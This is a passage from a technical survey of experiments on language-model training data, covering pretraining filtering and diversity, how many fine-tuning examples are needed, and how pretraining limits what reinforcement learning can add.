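| All three | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |

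At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on the most strictly filtered text scored 5.1 points higher than the one trained on the random sample, a slightly larger lead than before. When training was doubled to 200 billion tokens, the first model went through its filtered text 7.2 times while the second saw only new text, yet the first stayed well ahead. It also kept its lead after both were fine-tuned on instructions.

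A model trained on randomly sampled text for the first half of training and filtered text for the second scored 37.6, better than with random text throughout but worse than with filtered text throughout. Another team's filtered set of 21 billion tokens scored 33.1 after nearly five passes, below the random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute the low score to the weaker models used to sort that team's text.

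Sedova and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They mixed scarce high-quality English text with plentiful ordinary web text and measured loss on the kind of text their classifier rated as high-quality. The top 1% of pages contained only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, keeping the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, keeping the top 5% had worked best.

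The number of repetitions explains much of the difference. If a tenth of 30 billion training tokens comes from a 26-million-token set, the model reads that set about 115 times, compared with 3.6 or 7.2 times in the German experiments. Sedova and colleagues found that a scarce set can be repeated 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with fresh ordinary text, because the fresh text keeps the model learning and makes overfitting less likely. The best number of repetitions rose with the training budget and fell with model size, since larger models memorise faster. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, for code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, the best number barely depended on the amount of unique text. If that holds widely, developers can find the best number with a small model.

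### Selecting for diversity

A classifier scores each page separately, so it can accept a thousand pages that are much alike. Two methods from 2026 score the selection as a whole. One of them, *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), starts from the change that each document would make to a small model's parameters. Its diversity score is roughly the number of independent directions among these changes. The score would be 1 if every document changed the parameters in the same direction, and 100 if the documents divided evenly among a hundred perpendicular directions. A random set of 500,000 documents scored 315, and a set of the same size selected by the method scored about 800.

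They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using half of each of two corpora. The averages over ten benchmarks were:

| Selection | DCLM (strictly filtered) | FineWeb (lightly filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Both | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Choosing documents for both quality and diversity did best on both corpora, even though these documents had lower average quality scores than those chosen for quality alone. The apparent harm from quality filtering on FineWeb comes from a single benchmark of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where the score dropped from 64.1 to 49.5. Without BoolQ, quality filtering beats random selection by about 1.1 points, and choosing for both beats quality alone by about 0.6. The results still favor adding diversity, but the effect is small enough that differences between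 training runs could account for part of it.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, use document embeddings instead. Their score for a new document is

$$\ell(z) = \sum_i \frac{\tilde z_i^{\,2}}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}$$

where *z̃ᵢ* measures how far the document points in direction *i*, σᵢ² is the share of the existing selection that lies in that direction, and λ is a small constant. A document in a direction that makes up 0.1% of the selection scores about a hundred times as high as one in a direction that makes up 10%. The method adds the highest-scoring documents, updates the shares and repeats.

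On Common Crawl, models with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 48.9% on seven benchmarks when this method kept 40% of the text, compared with 47.7% for random selection. Selecting text to match Wikipedia and books did worse than random selection, at 44.8%. Ma and colleagues also found that a popular quality classifier removed much of the crawl's code-related text, and that models trained on its selection were worse at predicting code, a loss that a test of general knowledge would not have revealed. The classifier removed programming pages because they didn't resemble the questions and answers in ordinary prose that it was trained on.

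### Reconciling the results

The experiments that seem to contradict each other gave their models very different amounts of filtered text. Dividing by model size makes this visible (for Mohri and colleagues, the filtered text is RefinedWeb):

| Experiment | Parameters | Filtered tokens per parameter | Training tokens per parameter | Better data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues, small sample | 1 billion | 0.09 | 0.7 | Unfiltered |
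| Mohri and colleagues, large sample | 1 billion | 1.3 | 100 | Unfiltered |
| Fang and colleagues | 12.6 billion | 2 | 20 | Filtered |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 1 billion | 28 | 100 | Filtered |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 350 million | 80 | 571 | Filtered |

Models did better on the unfiltered crawl when the filtered dataset was very small relative to the model. Filtering helped when there was more filtered text, or when training was too short for repetition of that text to stop helping. The German models were trained under conditions far from those in which Mohri and colleagues saw filtering fail, so the two results don't contradict each other. The table can't show where filtering starts to hurt, because the studies also differ in their filters and in what they count as "broad" data. For example, Fang and colleagues' broad dataset was RefinedWeb, which Mohri and colleagues used as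 their filtered dataset.

Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best filter became looser even when no data repeated, so running out of good text can't be the only reason to filter less. Model capacity is probably the other reason. Both usually apply at once, because developers with more compute tend to train larger models on more tokens. This makes it risky to predict the best filter from small runs, particularly runs without repetition. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that the usual formulas for predicting loss work well when every document is new but become unreliable once documents repeat.

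The choice of measure also favours either filtered or unfiltered text. Loss on varied text favours breadth because it rises with every kind of writing a model predicts badly. Most benchmarks consist of short factual or common-sense questions, and a filter can favour text that helps a model answer them. The German study, Fang and colleagues' main comparison and BETR all used benchmarks, while Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss. This difference can't fully explain the conflicting results, because two of Mohri and colleagues' three test collections were educational or textbook-like, and unfiltered text gave better results on each of them. But a filter can still look better than it is because of the measure used, as the discarded programming pages show.

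Neither measure directly tests the model coverage that RL needs. A filter that raises first-try accuracy could still remove the rare pages that some good answers depend on, and pass@N at large *N* would better detect this.

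## Experiments on post-training data: few excellent examples or many

A filtered pretraining corpus still has billions of tokens, but several well-known post-training results come from SFT on about 1,000 examples. People often cite these results as evidence that demonstrations should be few and excellent. That advice combines the claim that careful selection improves a dataset with the claim that a small dataset is enough, or even better than a large one. Most of the experiments changed selection and size together, so the most useful comparisons hold one of the two fixed.

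### LIMA and the style-only view

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 pairs from community websites, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they kept well-upvoted answers and dropped any that were too short, too long or in the first person. The prompts covered many subjects, and the responses shared the tone of a helpful assistant.

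On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca, a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The two models' datasets differed in who wrote the responses as well as in size, so Zhou and colleagues tested quality and quantity separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples in each set, filtering for quality raised the grade by half a point, but training on up to 16 times as many filtered examples didn't raise it further.

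"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. As further support, the paper reported that adding 30 multi-turn conversations to the 1,000 training examples raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

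These results may not have depended much on careful curation. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 longest responses from standard instruction datasets. Two language models acting as judges rated the resulting models above those trained on LIMA's examples or on examples selected using GPT-3.5's quality scores. The researchers suggest that long responses may contain more to learn from, but the judges may also be biased toward long answers.

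Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that such judges can strongly prefer the less accurate model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's answers 0.24% of the time.

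They also fine-tuned models on growing numbers of task examples and sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Accuracy *P* roughly followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If *b* were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law has to break down eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it looks nothing like the flat curve in LIMA. This is probably because LIMA's curve measured how helpful the answers seemed.

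Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the argument by making the hypothesis measurable. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, trained parameters, or examples to fine-tune on. It compresses text using the model's predictions, so examples to which the model already assigns high probability take up few bits.

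A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. None of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% unaided. With a program of 151 kilobytes, Olmo 3 reached 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. The smaller SmolLM3's GSM8K score stopped improving only when its program reached about 6 gigabytes.

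Most of the improvement therefore took few bits, while the last few points took many or were out of reach. This helps explain how LIMA and the power law could both look right. But a short program can change more than a model's style. If a few bits are enough to make a model reason step by step, they still greatly change what it gets right. Interconnects similarly objects that LIMA shows how much a few samples can change a model, but not that they are enough for harder abilities. It puts the rough industry norm for instruction tuning at a million prompts.

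### s1 and LIMO

In 2025, two teams argued for small datasets in competition mathematics, where test questions have right answers. Both took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and fine-tuned it on long pieces of written-out reasoning called traces.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write a trace for each. They removed examples with technical or formatting faults, then every question that either the starting model or its 7-billion-parameter sibling could answer. From the remaining 24,496 they repeatedly picked a field at random and then a question in it, favouring long traces, until they had 1,000 examples from 50 fields. (They had set aside 384 of these earlier, from sources they trusted.) They also trained on other selections from the same pool:

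| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly across fields | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 by all the criteria | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. On AIME's 30 problems, training on the selected examples led to four more correct answers than training on a random set of the same size. Training on the full set added one more, a difference well within the margin of error. The smaller set was therefore no better than the full set, but training on it took 7 GPU hours instead of 394.

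An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the final answers in s1's selected set, so an example could count as "excellent" without a correct answer. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME. A different teacher model wrote its training solutions, so the gap between it and s1 doesn't measure the effect of the number of examples alone, but s1 doesn't show that 1,000 examples are enough to reach the best possible performance.

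For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions. They discarded problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that much stronger models also often failed to solve. For each problem they chose a correct solution with clear organisation, detail at the difficult steps and frequent checking. A model trained on these 817 examples scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. The same starting model scored 6.5% after training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions and 50.2% after training on 114,000 examples from the OpenThoughts project.

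This isn't a test of 817 examples against 100,000. NuminaMath's solutions came from other writers and had a different style, and training on them pushed the model below its starting score of 16.5%. Two smaller experiments are more informative because they held the number of problems at 500:

- With the same problems throughout, the best of five grades of solution beat the worst by about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500.
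- With R1 writing all the solutions, past AIME problems gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than easy problems from the MATH collection.

The second result partly reflects practice on the same kind of exam, although training on the AIME problems also gave the best MATH500 score, 91.2%. It suggests that most of LIMO's result didn't need an elaborate search for examples, because training on 500 old exam problems with R1's solutions came within 6 points of training on LIMO's 817 hand-picked examples.

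### Scaling up with OpenThoughts

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested common beliefs about data quality one at a time, keeping the best choice at each step. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. In most of them, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

The source of the questions mattered, with a gap of 17 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions. Difficulty also mattered, and keeping the questions that a model rated hardest, or those that drew the longest answers, beat random selection by 4 to 6 points. Selecting questions with the classifiers and embedding methods common in pretraining worked less well.

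Removing wrong answers didn't help. In mathematics, training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0, against 41.6 for training on the same number of answers chosen at random. Training on solutions by QwQ-32B gave higher averages than training on solutions by R1, even though R1 was the stronger problem-solver, outscoring QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on an engineering entrance exam.

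Guha and colleagues then applied the whole recipe to 1.2 million examples, including 850,000 in mathematics and 250,000 in programming. On the three mathematics tests, the average score rose from 71.6 with 31,600 mathematics examples from QwQ-32B to 84.2 with the full set. On the three programming tests, the score rose from 29.5 with 31,600 programming examples to 42.6 with the full set. The recipe was nearly the same in these comparisons, so they are good evidence that more data of similar quality helps. Quality still mattered at that size. The project's previous release had a million examples chosen by an older recipe, and the model trained on them scored 38.7% on AIME 2025, against 53.3% for the new model.

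Guha and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on their own data, s1's updated set and LIMO's set, and their data gave the best results. A thousand examples had looked sufficient partly because the earlier teams started with a much larger and more capable model.

### Changing size and selection separately

In general instruction tuning, the benefit of selection has been smaller. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) used a model to label every example in two large open datasets, Tulu 3's SFT mixture and SmolTalk, by task type, prompt quality and response quality. It then selected from both to build a mixture of 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than either. A Llama model averaged 51.62 after training on the new mixture, 51.38 on SmolTalk and 50.32 on Tulu. The new mixture saves some computation, but its slight lead may come from combining the best parts of two datasets rather than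 from dropping weak examples.

The cleanest separation of size from selection comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model to reason in a language with little training text. It scored every reasoning example for the structure of its trace, then trained on three sets with the same recipe:

| Examples | Selection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 62,562 | All | 69.5 |
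| 15,607 | Best structure | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | Random | 69.0 |

The team had predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points. An earlier comparison had seemed to show that smaller datasets were better, but those datasets came from different versions of the corpus. Without the random subset, the first two rows would have looked like more evidence that "less is more". The half-point difference is 0.31 standard errors (one standard error is about 1.6 points), so the experiment can't rule out a benefit of about 2 points. It also tested only one measure of quality. Still, most papers that recommend a selected subset would be more convincing if they also tested a random one.

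A larger dataset can also help by including more varied solutions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) took 39,623 pairs of prompts and correct responses, with up to eight responses per prompt, and trained on a half, a quarter or an eighth of the responses, repeating them to keep the amount of computation the same. Scores on general reasoning tests fell as the number of different responses fell. Guha and colleagues found that, with the total fixed at 31,600 examples, 16 answers to each question worked about as well as one answer to each of many more questions. New solutions to the same problems therefore seem to be a good substitute for new problems, but repeating the same solutions is not.

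At the other extreme, *Interaction Scaling* (2026) started with 37 examples. Adding 13 that a judge had rejected, or 20 from a weaker teacher, lowered the share of acceptable results from 44% to 33%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages fit a test of about 18 tasks, where the drop would be from eight successes to six. Even a reliable drop would show only that adding worse examples hurts.

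### Quality relative to what?

The word "quality" covered quite different things in these experiments:

| Study | What made an example good | What the judgement relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A useful answer in an assistant's tone | Votes and the team's taste |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | A question the model failed, with a long trace, from a varied set of fields | The starting model and its sibling |
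| Ye and colleagues | A very hard problem with a careful, self-checking solution | Strong models and the team's reading |
| Guha and colleagues | Whatever raised the average score | Eight tests and one starting model |
| *Fixing It in Post* | A highly rated prompt and response | The model that rated them |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | A well-structured trace | A structure score |

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that several of these qualities depend on more than the example itself. Correctness depends on the checker, which may reject a right answer in an unusual format. Difficulty depends on the model, because one model may always fail a problem that another solves half the time and a third always solves. A list of "hard problems" therefore goes out of date when the model changes. Difficulty also depends on how many attempts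 the model gets and how randomly it samples.

QwQ-32B taught a 7-billion-parameter model better than R1 did, which ranking the two on problem-solving would not have predicted. Length is only a rough sign of difficulty, and the evidence conflicts on whether to select examples by it. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that choosing questions a strong model rates as hard works better than choosing long traces. Guha and colleagues found that difficulty ratings worked best for programming, but answer length worked best for mathematics and science.

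Polishing an example can remove the useful part. Li and colleagues note that when a model learns to operate software, a cleaned-up record of a successful attempt leaves out the failed actions and the recoveries from them.

### Which prompts RL can learn from

In RL the model writes the responses, so the quality of the data depends mostly on whether a prompt produces a useful comparison. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt, and a correct one scores 1. If *k* of them are correct, the average score is *p* = *k*/8, and the advantages after dividing by the spread are

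$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

In the top and bottom rows, every response's score equals the group average, so the group has no effect on the model, even though generating it took as much compute as any other. At a pass rate of 50%, less than 1% of groups fall in those rows, compared with 43% at a pass rate of 10% or 90%. Larger groups help with hard prompts. At a pass rate of 1%, going from 8 samples to 64 raises the share of groups with at least one success from about 8% to nearly half.

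DAPO, the RL method related to GRPO, drops groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. Li and colleagues describe another system, Skywork-OR1, that estimates difficulty separately for different versions of the model. In both cases, the set of useful prompts changes during training, so a team that collects only prompts of medium difficulty for its starting model will run short of useful ones as the model improves.

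The s1 and LIMO filters would work badly for RL because they favoured problems that their models usually failed. In RL, all eight attempts at such a problem would often fail, producing no update. Choosing hard problems is therefore reasonable for SFT with a capable teacher, but RL needs hard problems that the model sometimes solves.

RL can also reuse prompts more freely than SFT can reuse demonstrations, because each pass produces new responses. Sampling eight responses in each of ten passes gives 80 attempts at one problem. This may be why RL can work well with a modest number of prompts. Interconnects reports that RL on a few thousand prompts can far outperform supervised training on millions of mathematics examples, though the models compared were also different.

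Rewarding wrong answers does the most damage on hard prompts. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 1% of the rewarded responses are wrong. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, about 91% of the rewarded responses are wrong, and a lone false success in a group of eight gets the largest advantage in the table. False rejections can teach the model a preference about notation along with the mathematics. If four of eight responses are right but the checker rejects two of them for writing 0.5 as 1/2, those two get the same penalty as the wrong answers.

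These errors happen in practice. Li and colleagues describe rule-based checkers that reject equivalent answers and model judges that reward certain trigger words. They also cite experiments in which spurious rewards, which don't track correctness, had different effects on different base models. A random reward favours no response on average, so it can't teach a model which answers are right. If scores rise anyway, the cause must be something else, such as a side effect of the algorithm that strengthens the model's existing behaviours. Researchers therefore need to test an RL method on more than one model, and compare it with a deliberately useless reward, before crediting its data for an improvement.

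### When a small set is enough

A small SFT set works when the model can already do most of the task and needs to learn when and how to do it. An older Qwen model of the same size scored only 10% on AIME after training on LIMO's 817 examples. A small set also works better when the larger pool varies in quality, so that selection can remove the weaker examples. It helps, too, if the team wants only one kind of ability, because a thousand mathematics traces won't cover everything people ask an assistant.

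The best evidence that using fewer sources helps comes from Guha and colleagues' mixing experiments. Training on programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, against 36.4 for sixteen sources. But the total stayed at 31,600 questions, so using sixteen sources meant replacing most of the questions from the best two with questions from worse ones. Using only one source gave 39.9, which suggests that some variety helped. The experiments show that more variety doesn't make up for a large loss of quality, at least on these tests, but not that adding other good sources to the best two would hurt.

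*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than quantity, and that adding data sometimes lowers performance. In some of those cases, the added data was bad. But Javanmard and colleagues' regression model predicts that even good additions can do harm, by overwriting what a model learned in pretraining. Training on all 59,000 of s1's examples caused no visible harm of this kind, but all three tests were in mathematics and science, so they would have missed damage to other abilities, such as translation or conversation.

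Narrowing can also reduce a model's coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, without lowering first-try accuracy much. In a tiny test in *Interaction Scaling*, fine-tuning on the model's own judge-approved responses lowered single-attempt success from 31% to 28% and success within three attempts from 56% to 39%. The main comparisons in s1, LIMO and OpenThoughts would have missed such a loss because they measured only single-answer accuracy.

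Small SFT sets are mostly small because good demonstrations take a lot of work to produce, and there is little evidence that a smaller set produces a better model. Even the small sets took a lot of work. Muennighoff and colleagues generated 59,000 traces to obtain 1,000, and Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and ran strong models on those that survived the first filter. Selection saved them training time, 387 GPU hours in s1's case. *From Weeks to Hours* tries to avoid the larger job of generating full traces for every candidate by predicting which questions will lead to good reasoning before a teacher model has finished writing it out. If that becomes reliable, teams will be able to produce more good examples, and OpenThoughts suggests that they should use them.

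## Experiments on how pretraining limits and shapes post-training

Most of the data experiments so far changed only one stage of training. A smaller group of studies either compared a model before and after post-training or changed the data in both stages, so they can show how much pretraining determines the results of post-training. This influence is most disputed for RL. Because RL reinforces only what the model samples, it might never teach a model to solve a problem that the base model couldn't have solved with enough attempts.

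### Sampling the base model hundreds of times

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing pass@N before and after RL, with *N* as high as 1,024. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%, average first-try accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

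Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems, using open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RL it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

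A model given hundreds of attempts might guess a numerical answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and for 23 of 25 with the RL-trained model. The results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

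Their measurements during a single RL run are more informative than the final comparison:

| RL steps | Olympiad problems, pass@1 | Olympiad problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled first-try accuracy and barely changed pass@256. On the olympiad problems, the next 300 steps raised first-try accuracy by about 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, all six ended slightly above the base model in pass@256 on MATH500, and three matched or slightly exceeded it on the olympiad problems. The evidence here that RL doesn't enlarge the set of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that RL shrinks it. Whether the set shrinks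 seems to depend on how long training lasts.

By contrast, a model trained with SFT on reasoning from another model, DeepSeek's R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if off-policy data can show a model solutions it would almost never sample.

Whether a model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. For ordinary text that is nearly impossible, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. Suppose RL raises the probability of a correct proof from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The chance of getting at least one correct proof in 128 attempts (pass@128) then rises from about 1% to 72%. One could call that a new ability or the amplification of an old one, but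 a user who runs 128 attempts will now usually get a proof that they would rarely have gotten before.

### Longer, broader and better-aimed RL

One objection is that the RL runs were too short. NVIDIA's Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) trains for many more steps on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that ProRL's developers argue it made some problems solvable that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved.

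NVIDIA later reported that these longer runs also plateaued. It introduced BroRL, which samples more responses to each prompt instead of adding training steps, so that rare successes are more likely to appear. Yue and colleagues had already found that going from 8 to 32 responses per prompt slightly raised pass@128, though the base model still scored higher.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's output to a few solutions and make it worse at other problems. In their run of 20 passes over the training problems, the last 15 raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to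 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also followed individual problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. Part of this turnover would happen without training, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256.

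Their stronger evidence comes from training only on problems where all eight sampled responses had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. With no successes to reinforce, the updates could only make the failed answers less likely. The model may have found new methods, or it may just have spread its attempts more widely.

Another complication is that models must answer within a token limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models, including a version of ProRL, with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. Yang divided each change in first-try accuracy into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. To allow for luck, the last part subtracts the reverse case, where only the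 starting model succeeded.

Problems newly solved after RL added at most 2.1 percentage points to scores on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from models finishing more of their answers within it. On the problems where RL had helped most at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and their starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens. The study's version of ProRL was trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and its whole gain in physics came from finishing more answers.

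This test counted a problem as beyond a model after only eight failed attempts, so it should have made new abilities easy to find. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only 3.5% held up when resampled or read. But the starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which may have left less for RL to add.

### RL at the edge of what a model can do

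Nobody knows exactly what data released models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining small models on artificial arithmetic stories that each needed 2 to 10 operations. They then ran RL on stories of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

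On stories of up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, regardless of which stories it trained on. RL on stories of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those stories and on stories of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The improvement reached 42%. There was no such improvement when RL used stories that pretraining had already covered or that were far too hard.

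In a second experiment, pretraining included long stories in one setting but only two-operation stories in another. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model didn't learn to solve long stories in that setting. With 1%, it learned to solve stories of up to 20 operations. The pretraining data therefore had to include the elements of the task, but not complete examples of it. The coverage theory leaves out this kind of generalisation.

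*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found something similar in a more realistic setting. It applied RL directly to checkpoints from the middle of a 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on school-level word problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs failed completely. Pass@32 rose too. When SFT on one solution per problem came first, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, and the paper concludes that SFT is what narrows the model.

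SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs also skipped SFT, and their base models still outscored the RL-trained ones when given enough attempts. The small model had more room to improve, and 32 attempts is a much less demanding test than several hundred. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the gain from RL on competition problems much more than making the model four times larger. The larger model started from a higher score, but RL didn't raise its score by more.

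As of late 2026, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view for RL of ordinary length on subjects that pretraining covered well. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites work that matched RL's results by resampling from the base model without further training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a planned long run after finding that, with 64 attempts each, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the RL model solved 19. The team acknowledged that it hadn't tested ProRL's recipe.

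Zhang and colleagues' models learned to solve much longer problems, so RL can take a model beyond what it could do after pretraining, at least in any realistic number of attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly describes the limit as depending on the base model, the task and the length of training. These experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so we still don't know how far prolonged RL can take a large model.

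### Placing reasoning data early or late

If RL depends this much on the base model, developers might do better to put reasoning examples into pretraining than to save them all for SFT. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested this at NVIDIA with four sets of questions and worked answers:

| Dataset | Contents | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 336 billion tokens of uneven quality: 56% mathematics, 17% code, 27% science and general reasoning | About 550 tokens on average |
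| High-quality | The 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples: 71% mathematics, 21% code, 8% science | Over 10,000 tokens on average |
| Mixed | Both of the above | Mostly short |
| Long-answer | About 2% of the diverse set, roughly three quarters of it mathematics | Over 4,096 tokens each |

They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on a trillion tokens. The baseline saw only a general corpus, which already included mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from the diverse, high-quality or mixed set. They then fine-tuned the models on 4.8 million reasoning examples and ran RL on two of them.

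| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT on the high-quality set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| High-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Mixed | 64.1 | 51.0 |

(The two columns use different tests, and those after SFT are harder.)

Pretraining on the diverse set gave scores 9 points higher than pretraining on the high-quality set, and the lead remained after SFT. For SFT itself, the high-quality set worked better. The three models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 45.0 after SFT on the high-quality set, compared with 31.5 on the diverse set. Akter and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more in pretraining and quality matters more in SFT. They also conclude that SFT can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining, because doubling the amount of SFT raised the baseline only to 34.0.

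After RL, the baseline averaged 37.9 and the model with mixed pretraining data averaged 56.7. The second model led by about 25 points on the two AIME tests. The average gap narrowed from 20.8 points after SFT to 18.7 after RL on the same eight tests, although Akter and colleagues describe it as still widening. RL therefore preserved most of the large advantage from the early data but did not add to it.

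### What else differed between the datasets

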